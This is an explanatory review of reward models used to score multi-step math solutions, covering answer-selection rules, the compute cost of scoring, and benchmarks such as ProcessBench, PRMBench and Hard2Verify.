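# Reward models for multi-step reasoning: how their accuracy is measured and whether cheaper scoring keeps answers correct

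## How a reward model chooses among solutions and what scoring costs

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the output of another model. In research on reasoning, that output is usually a written solution to a mathematics problem, and the score estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. The language model that writes the solutions is called the generator, and many papers call the reward model a verifier. When a system answers a question, the generator can write several solutions, and the system uses the scores to choose which one to show the user. The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to write high-scoring solutions more often.

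The problems take several steps to solve. In a typical one from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3, and the task is to find how much food the dogs need in a week. A solver has to find 15 kilograms a day for the shepherds and 6 for the bulldogs, add them to get 21, and multiply by seven to get 147. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a single slip usually ruins the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes an attempt by its largest model that multiplied the food per dog by seven, left out the number of dogs, and ended at 56.

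A second attempt at the same problem may well come out right, because language models generate text partly by chance. They produce one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model gives nearly the same solution every time. Cobbe and colleagues used zero to get one answer and 0.7 to get a hundred different ones. A different token early on can lead to a different method or a different mistake. Newer generators often correct their own errors as they write, but their answers still vary from sample to sample.

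Because samples vary, drawing more of them raises the chance that at least one is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for N samples. A generator that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, and an 89% chance in ten. The share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct is called pass@N. It limits the accuracy of any method of choosing among the candidates, since no scorer can pick a correct solution that the generator never wrote.

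Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to use this with a trained reward model. They trained a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. A separate model then learned to predict those labels. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidates and the system returned the one with the highest score. The generator and reward model each had 6 billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training), and the system slightly beat a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered each GSM8K problem once. OpenAI described the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the reward model scores too highly.

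### Kinds of reward model

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by how much of the solution each score covers and by whether the model writes anything before it gives the score.

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, r, between 0 and 1. The training label y is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training reduces −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which moves r towards y. Some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and they also get a label of 1.

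A process reward model scores each step. Its training sums the same quantity over all the steps, so every step needs its own label. In the kennel problem, such a model could give high scores to the first two multiplications and a low score to an incorrect addition, whereas an outcome reward model would only give the whole solution a low score.

A discriminative reward model reads the solution once and outputs a number. Developers usually build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a score. A generative reward model keeps the next-token predictor, so it can write an assessment of the solution, often line by line, before giving a verdict. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" after its assessment. Assessments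 vary from sample to sample, as solutions do, so developers can sample several for the same solution and average their scores. Either kind of model can score whole solutions or single steps.

### Rules for choosing an answer

Suppose a generator writes five solutions to one problem, ending in the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15. A reward model scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, in that order. The correct answer is 15.

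Majority voting returns the most common answer, regardless of scores. Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring candidate. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In the formulas below, sᵢ is the i-th candidate, aᵢ its final answer, r(sᵢ) its score, and n(a) the number of candidates that end in answer a. "Arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity after it largest. The last column includes a sixth candidate, which answers 7 and has a score of 0.95.

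| Rule | Formula | Five candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | arg maxₐ n(a) | 12, by 3 votes to 2 (wrong) | 12 (wrong) |
| Best-of-N | final answer of arg maxᵢ r(sᵢ) | 15, with 0.9 (right) | 7, with 0.95 (wrong) |
| Weighted voting | arg maxₐ Σ r(sᵢ), over all i with aᵢ = a | 15, by 1.5 to 0.9 (right) | 15, by 1.5 to 0.95 and 0.9 (right) |

A single overrated solution can make best-of-N choose a wrong answer, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Weighted voting is less vulnerable to one scoring error, but it can still favor a wrong answer because many solutions reach it, though to a lesser degree than majority voting. If the generator had written three more solutions ending in 12, each with a score of 0.3, the total for 12 would have been 1.8 and weighted voting would have chosen it.

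Majority voting is the usual baseline for reward models because it doesn't need one. It became popular through *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which tested it with up to 40 samples per problem, and papers often call it self-consistency. With 40 samples from the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the generator produces most often. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can therefore win if the wrong answers are scattered. But if more than 30% of samples share the same wrong answer, adding samples makes that answer more likely to win.

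Results with real reward models are also mixed, and the best rule depends on the problems as well as on the reward model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B and scored them with their own process reward model, also called Math-Shepherd. On GSM8K, majority voting reached 88.2%, weighted voting 92.5% and best-of-N 93.3%. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, majority voting reached 45.4%, best-of-N 47.0% and weighted voting 48.1%.

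Several rules combine voting with scoring. Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-scoring candidates vote, and found that with 100 candidates it was best to let the top three to five vote. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also tests a rule called pessimistic verification. It takes the mean score of the candidates behind an answer and subtracts a penalty, α ln N / (n(a) + 1), which is larger for answers with little support. With the paper's preferred α of 0.5, the rule would still get the six-candidate example wrong, because the single 7 has 0.50 left after its penalty and the correct answer, 15, has 0.45. Values of α between about 0.67 and 3 would select the correct answer. Above 3, the penalty outweighs the scores and the rule returns 12, as majority voting does.

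### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model scores each step, but all of these rules except majority voting need one score per solution. Three common ways to combine the step scores are to multiply them, take the lowest, or take the last. Of the three invented solutions below, each method gives the highest score to a different one.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
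|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for each of six steps | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.95, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores treats them as independent probabilities that each step is correct, so it penalises long solutions even when every step looks good. Taking the minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. Using the last step's score makes sense if the model has learned to estimate, at each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer, because the final estimate then accounts for all the earlier steps.

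Experiments support the link between the training labels and the best rule. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last step's score worked better than the minimum or the product, although earlier researchers had preferred the minimum. This was probably because the labels for this reward model recorded how often a step led to a correct answer, while earlier work had used right-or-wrong labels. The choice of rule can also make little difference. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product when choosing among eight candidates from three generators of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the averages over three test sets differed by at most one percentage point. The combined score can then be used in best-of-N or weighted voting. *SCAN* (2025) reports better answers from voting weighted by the minimum than from taking the candidate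 with the highest minimum.

Two rules can have similar accuracy but choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps. QwQ-32B-Preview generated 32 candidates for each problem, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Qwen scored them. On 500 GSM8K problems, both rules answered 447 correctly but picked different solutions for 121. On MATH-500, they picked different solutions for 216 problems, and the product answered 372 correctly while the geometric mean answered 369. This difference matters if someone wants to read or reuse the reasoning, rather than only the final answer.

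### What scoring costs

When researchers call a scorer "cheap", they may mean that it needs few labels to train, uses little computation per score, or keeps the user's wait short.

Labels for outcome reward models take little work to produce when the training problems come with answers, because a program can check solutions against them. Step labels are harder to produce. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes human labels as accurate but expensive and limited in scale, and automatic ones as plentiful but prone to propagating errors. Wang and colleagues avoided human labels by having a language model continue the solution eight times from each step. In the simpler of their two schemes, a step counts as good if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer. A six-step solution needs up to 48 continuations, and they collected about 440,000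 solutions in this way. Developers only have to do the labelling once, before the reward model goes into use.

Computation, by contrast, recurs with every score. The usual measure is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the total is roughly

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

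The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which also includes a term that grows with the length of the text but stays small at ordinary lengths. By this rule, a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs to read a solution of 1,000 tokens, and the total grows in proportion to the number of solutions, N. If the model also writes an assessment of 2,000 tokens for each solution, the number of tokens triples, and so does the compute. That length is realistic, since Singhi and colleagues allowed their fine-tuned generative reward models 2,048 tokens per assessment, twice the limit for a solution. Averaging over several assessments of each solution multiplies the compute again.

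By the same arithmetic, a system that writes 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter generator and scores them all with a reward model of equal size performs almost seven times as many operations per problem as a 175-billion-parameter model that writes one solution of the same length. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had matched a much larger model, but with more computation per answer. Later researchers have often insisted on compute-matched comparisons, which hold the total computation for generating and scoring equal.

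Reading and writing a solution differ much more in time than in FLOPs. A processor can work on all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel, but a model must write tokens one at a time, and the processor must fetch all the model's parameters from memory again for each one. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates the time to read a text as 2 × parameters × tokens, divided by the processor's computing speed. It approximates the time to write one token as 2 × parameters, divided by the speed at which memory delivers data, assuming each parameter takes up two bytes. For a model of 7 billion parameters on a processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations and fetches 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, reading 1,000 tokens takes about a twentieth of a second and writing 1,000 takes seven seconds.

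Energy measurements show a gap at least as wide. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B on an NVIDIA A100 processor. With efficient serving software and a text of about 1,000 tokens, writing one token used roughly 850 times as much energy as reading one. With less efficient software, the ratio was between about 150 and 230. They ran one request at a time, but a busy server handles many requests together and fetches the parameters once for all of them, which should narrow the gap.

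Montgomery and colleagues measured the whole process on problems from AIME 2025, a demanding school competition. They generated 32 solutions per problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then scored them with either a discriminative reward model with 1.5 billion parameters or Heimdall, a generative reward model with 32 billion.

| Task, for 32 solutions | FLOPs | Seconds on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
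| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 |
| Scoring, discriminative (1.5 billion parameters) | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 |
| Scoring, generative (32 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ for one assessment each | 3,424 for two assessments each |

By these figures, discriminative scoring adds 2% to the computation and about 0.1% to the waiting time, while a single round of generative assessments takes more computation than writing the solutions did. Much of the discriminative model's advantage comes from its smaller size. Heimdall needs about 76 times as many FLOPs, but by the rule above a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 21 times as many FLOPs per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The length of the text they process accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. The smaller model also read a shortened text, since Montgomery and colleagues removed the generator's long private reasoning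 and kept only the solution.

Time does not always grow in proportion to computation. In tests by Montgomery and colleagues, generating four candidates took 288 seconds, only 15 seconds longer than generating one, because the processor had spare capacity. Beyond about eight candidates, the time roughly doubled with each doubling of N, and 128 candidates took an hour and a half.

### The problem sets

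Most of the evidence on reward models comes from six problem sets. GSM8K has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps. MATH has high-school competition problems, and many researchers use a subset of 500, called MATH-500, to save computation. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have olympiad-level math problems, and OlympiadBench also includes physics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 new problems a year, so a gap of three percentage points between two methods can be a difference of one problem. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and its hardest subset is called Diamond.

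Current frontier models solve nearly all the problems in these tests. The top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results was 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations. GSM8K is easier than any of them, and the best models can now solve olympiad problems too. When a generator is right 95% of the time on the first try, a perfect reward model can add at most five percentage points. Researchers have therefore mostly used small open generators to measure the benefit of scoring, since these still get many of the problems wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, solved 51.9% of AIME 2025 problems with a single sample.

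### Three views of where to spend

Researchers mostly agree on how much compute scoring takes, but they disagree about whether reward models that do better on tests of their judgement also lead to more correct answers, whether scorers that use little compute still work on hard or unfamiliar problems, and whether their scores are good enough to train on.

One view is that careful scoring is worth the extra compute. A correct solution is useless if the system doesn't pick it, and a scorer that examines the reasoning should be less likely to choose a wrong solution that looks right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues made an early case for checking each step. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models generally outperform discriminative ones, though they take more compute to run.

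Other researchers favour scorers that need little compute. Montgomery and colleagues argue that one quick reading of each solution, combined with voting, captures most of the benefit on a realistic budget. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) goes further and removes this separate reading. Its scorer is a tiny network that takes in the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors that a language model already computes as it writes each token. In weighted voting over 64 solutions per problem from generators such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, this scorer did better than a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and on GPQA Diamond.

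The remaining view is that most of the compute should go to generating solutions. Generating more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is correct, which any scorer needs in order to choose a correct one, and majority voting over them adds almost no compute. Singhi and colleagues found that for most practical compute budgets, majority voting over many solutions gave more correct answers than generative scoring of a few.

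## The benchmarks that test reward models on reasoning

The case for careful scoring depends on some reward models judging reasoning better than others, and researchers have built tests to measure this. They have a reward model judge finished solutions that people have already marked. Depending on the test, it has to find the first wrong step in a solution, judge every step, or pick the one correct solution out of several. Its benchmark accuracy is how well its judgements match the human ones. This differs from answer accuracy, which is the share of problems a whole system gets right when the reward model chooses among the generator's candidates.

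### ProcessBench

Papers on process reward models usually report a score on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first mistake. In one example from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then applies cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets cos 28°. The correct answer is 152. The mistake is in step 2, counting from zero, so the reward model should output 2. An output of 3 gets no credit, even though it also identifies the solution as wrong. For a solution without mistakes, the correct output is −1.

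The test stops at the first mistake because later steps are hard to judge. If a solver finds x = 2 where the true value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce a wrong answer.

The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. They also had a language model re-divide each solution into steps of similar scope, because some models start a new paragraph for every line and others rarely do.

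Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first mistake in each solution, using a reference solution. Three people labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had given the same label. The team discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. The first three annotators had often disagreed on the remaining solutions too, especially when the problem was hard and the solution contained a mistake.

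| Problem set | Right final answer but a wrong step | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first column of percentages shows how many of the solutions labelled "correct" for an outcome reward model would contain a mistake. On Omni-MATH, more than half would. This does no harm if the user only wants the final answer. The share depends on the generator and the problems. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used their own reward model to check a training set of solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, all with correct final answers. They estimated that 7% had faulty reasoning.

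On ProcessBench, a discriminative process reward model scores every step of a solution, and its answer is the first step that scores below a set threshold. A general language model can also serve as a generative reward model without special training. When prompted to check the solution, it writes an assessment and ends with a step number.

ProcessBench measures two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the reward model names the right step (a), and the other is the share of correct solutions that it accepts (b). The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

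F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, on human step labels. On the GSM8K part of the test, it found the mistake in 53.1% of flawed solutions and accepted 95.3% of correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2, while their ordinary average is 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, so a model can't score well by accepting nearly everything. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general mathematics model, accepted every correct GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the mistakes, which gave it an F1 of 26.8. A model's overall score is the average of its F1 on the four problem sets.

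### How scores on ProcessBench have changed

In December 2024, the specialised reward models scored lower than general language models that were only told to check the steps. The process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained scored 56.5. The best one released by other groups, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1, and Math-Shepherd scored 31.5. Among the general models, GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 with a majority vote over eight assessments, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

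Zheng and colleagues put much of the blame on automatic training labels like Math-Shepherd's. These labels mark a wrong step as good if a generator still reaches the right answer from it, a particular risk on hard problems. They also depend on which generator continued the solution. On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd found 14% of the mistakes.

Specialised models improved quickly in 2025. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists ProcessBench scores for three discriminative models: 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 76.0 for ActPRM-7B and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The paper also introduces FARE-20B, a generative reward model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token, and reports that it almost matched GPT-5 on the same benchmark.

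General models, including small ones, have also become better checkers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has no special training as a reward model. It scored 65.9 with the standard instruction, 69.9 with an instruction to be more critical, and 72.2 with a majority vote over four assessments. The last score is about as good as that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, whose developers used about 860,000 training examples. But o1-mini's score of 87.9 from 2024 is still higher than any of these later scores.

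Whether ProcessBench is now too easy depends on what one wants to measure. Wu and colleagues scored the same judgements by three standards. With eight votes and no reference answer, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right response for 84.7% of the solutions. Its score rose to 90.4% when a neighbouring step also counted as right, and to 96.2% when it only had to tell whether the solution contained a mistake. So in three quarters of its failures the model detected a mistake but named the wrong step, and about half of those misses were by a single step.

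Five of the seven models tested scored above 90 by the loosest standard, so the test can no longer separate strong reward models on that measure. Scores for locating mistakes still have some room to improve, although part of the remaining gap may be disagreement about where a mistake begins, since the annotators also disagreed about this. The looser standard is arguably the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which only needs sound solutions to score higher than flawed ones. The exact location of a mistake matters more when developers use step scores in training or when a generator has to repair its own work.

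### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to sort mistakes by type, whereas ProcessBench records only where a mistake is. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of human step labels that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a particular type of mistake. The test has 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps, and the reward model has to judge every step, not just find the first mistake.

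The items fall into three categories:

- Simplicity covers steps that are redundant or argue in a circle.
- Soundness covers false statements, steps that contradict each other, rules applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and statements with small, misleading changes. It also includes 165 items without any fault, which test whether the reward model accepts different correct solutions to the same problem.

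The score, PRMScore, combines two F1 values, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. F1 here has its more common meaning, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the reward model flags. Precision and recall for correct steps are defined the same way. Random guessing scores 50.

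The best score in 2025 was 68.8, reached by a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and by o1-mini, which was tested on a sample of 394 items. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, while Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, worse than guessing. Volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 items. Several reward models accepted most steps, including wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, for instance, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

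Simplicity was the hardest category for most models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 54.6 on it, against 73.9 on soundness. A low simplicity score isn't necessarily a weakness, because a redundant step is still true, and a reward model that has learned to predict correctness wouldn't be expected to penalize it. A high PRMScore therefore shows that a reward model can detect many kinds of fault, including some that don't affect whether the answer is right.

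Inserting faults by machine is quick but can give odd results. One published item asks for the product of four terms. GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product, and the rewritten solution ends by remarking that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A generator seems unlikely to write that about its own work. The detour also states the sum formula correctly, but that step is labelled "wrong", so a reward model loses credit for accepting a true identity. Song and colleagues had volunteers check a tenth of the items. The volunteers judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the sample is typical, up to 500 items could be faulty.

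Another problem is that PRMBench's original solutions come from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, which many developers use to train process reward models. Models trained on it may have been trained on the correct version of a solution, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes them from its PRMBench comparison. The overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, which is named after the dataset, scored only 52.0.

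### RewardBench 2 and other comparisons of whole solutions

Best-of-N needs a reward model to rank complete solutions, and step-checking tests don't measure that directly. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the reward model four responses to the same prompt, only one of them correct, and credit it only if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the many older tests that use pairs, which leaves a wider range for good reward models to score above chance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, one of which covers questions with several valid answers and uses a different format.

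The mathematics domain has 183 prompts, ranging from school geometry and physics to university calculus and chemistry. Malik and colleagues took them from questions people had asked chatbots, and chose ones that don't appear in other tests so that reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. They identified the correct response by majority vote among language models' answers, then checked every item by hand.

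In the 2025 scores, generative reward models led in mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 89.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a discriminative model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 77.6. Across all six domains, however, the Skywork model came first, with 84.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5. With 183 mathematics prompts, the standard error of a score near 80 is about three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Skywork in mathematics is therefore too large to be due to chance, but Skywork's lead of under three points over Claude Opus 4 (74.9) could be. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models with higher averages on the benchmark tended to give better best-of-N results, at least with the one generator they used.

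A high score here shows that a reward model can recognise a correct response, but not how it does so. It could check the reasoning, or it could solve the problem itself and compare answers.

Two older tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, use pairs of responses. Xu and colleagues report scores on RM-Bench of 93.8 for GPT-5 and 89.9 for gpt-oss-20B, which leave little room for improvement. JudgeBench is harder, partly because the judge has to choose the correct response regardless of which of the two comes first. GPT-5 scored 84.9 on it and gpt-oss-20B scored 59.4.

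### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on the mistakes of strong generators. It uses 80 problems from recent olympiads such as the IMO and the Putnam, with solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The final set contains 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours marking every step. For 78.5% of the items there is no short final answer to compare, so a reward model can't rely on knowing the result.

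A step counted as correct only if it was true and justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72.

Hard2Verify uses the same F1 formula as ProcessBench and shares one of its tasks, in which the model must identify the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. In another Hard2Verify task, the model judges each step. The table lists Hard2Verify results next to the ProcessBench scores that Zheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report.

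| Reward model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first wrong step | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 |

Pandit and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the Qwen reward models as doing worse than random guessing at finding the first wrong step. They assume a random guesser would score 50, but the solutions average about nine steps, so a guesser would pick the correct one less than half the time. The comparison is fair on the every-step task, where each step is judged right or wrong, and both Qwen reward models do score below 50 there.

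Models usually fail by being too lenient. As models get weaker, the share of mistakes they catch drops towards zero, while the share of correct steps they accept rises towards 100%. The two averages in the paper imply that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the mistakes. Pandit and colleagues also looked at individual errors by Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and Seed-OSS-36B did not flag the mistake.

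The strongest general models did much better. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on finding the first wrong step and 85.8 on judging every step, while gpt-oss-120b scored 60.6 and 74.6. Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b, whose every-step score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over as many as 16 short assessments barely improved gpt-oss-20B's results. This suggests that extra computation helps here only when it goes into one longer assessment, although the voting result comes from a single model.

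Later results on Hard2Verify are mixed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a score of 85.3 for GPT-5.4 on the every-step task, about the same as GPT-5's. GPT-5.4 may be no better at checking steps, or the remaining disagreements may be over steps where the human marks are debatable. Among smaller models, Zhou and colleagues report that FARE-20B scored 41.5 on finding the first wrong step, up from 31.4 for gpt-oss-20B, the model it was built on.

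*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models can grade complete proofs. Its VerifierBench set contains proofs written by language models, and the grader has to decide whether each one is valid. To get full credit, it must also give a rationale that agrees with the experts' and locate the error correctly. The best model in the July 2026 results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an F1 of 65.1. It graded 55.8% of the invalid proofs correctly, and the F1 implies that it did so for roughly 78% of the valid ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b passed more than 95% of valid proofs but graded only 32% of invalid ones correctly. Requiring a correct explanation lowered the average accuracy on invalid proofs by 12 points, so graders quite often reject a bad proof for the wrong reason, which a test that scored only the verdict would count as correct.

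### Tests beyond mathematics

Far fewer tests of step checking cover other subjects. MR-Ben has 5,975 human-marked solutions and draws on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic fields. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses MR-Ben the same way it uses ProcessBench, to test whether a model can find the first wrong step.

Song and colleagues also made a version of PRMBench with about 5,500 items in physics, chemistry and biology. They conclude that process reward models do worse in these sciences than in mathematics. The average score fell from 57.7 to about 55 in biology and chemistry, but the best model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which specialises in mathematics, scored 73.7 in biology and 71.4 in chemistry, up from 68.2 on the original test. The science version also omits the items with several correct solutions, on which nearly every model scores above 90, and this may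 account for some of the lower average. The results don't show that training on mathematics makes a reward model useless in other subjects. However, as in the original test, GPT-4o inserted the errors, and natural mistakes in biology may look quite different.

### What can go wrong inside a benchmark

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human labels in ProcessBench may be wrong, mostly on the hardest problems. They dropped disputed solutions, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier than real use, where a reward model also has to score unclear cases.

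Some reward models output a number on an arbitrary scale, so their results also depend on the threshold below which researchers count a score as "wrong". For Skywork's two models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and used it for all four parts. This slightly inflates the GSM8K score, because they chose the threshold using the same items they scored. A threshold that suits school problems also may not suit olympiad problems. When they picked the best threshold for each part separately, Skywork-PRM-7B's score on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mainly because it accepted 48% of the correct solutions instead of 32%.

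Four points wouldn't change the overall picture for that model, but papers often claim progress on smaller differences, and they don't all follow the same procedure:

- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets its thresholds on the MATH part instead of GSM8K.
- *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tries several formulas for turning scores into step verdicts, and for each model keeps the formula and threshold that work best on GSM8K.
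- *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) scores a family of reward models both on all the text up to the end of a step and on the step alone. The second method gave higher F1 for every model.
- Wu and colleagues calculate F1 from precision and recall, so their numbers don't match the standard ProcessBench score even for the same model.

A small difference between scores from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one reward model is better. Comparing models within a single paper is safer, but even then the instruction can affect the scores. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues asked general models either to name the first wrong step or to judge each step in turn, in which case the first step judged wrong counted as the answer. Judging each step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Gemini scored higher with both methods, but its lead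 grew from 7.3 to 29.2 points.

A single score can also hide a change in strictness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model in stages to accept fewer wrong steps. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the share of mistakes it found rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. It therefore rejected nearly twice as many correct solutions, but its F1 only fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Zhou and colleagues shifted this balance in Qwen3-8B without any training, by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states as it wrote its assessment. Strictness is thus partly adjustable, and the best level depends on the use. Rejecting anything doubtful may be suitable when filtering training data, but when choosing among a few candidates it risks discarding the only correct one.

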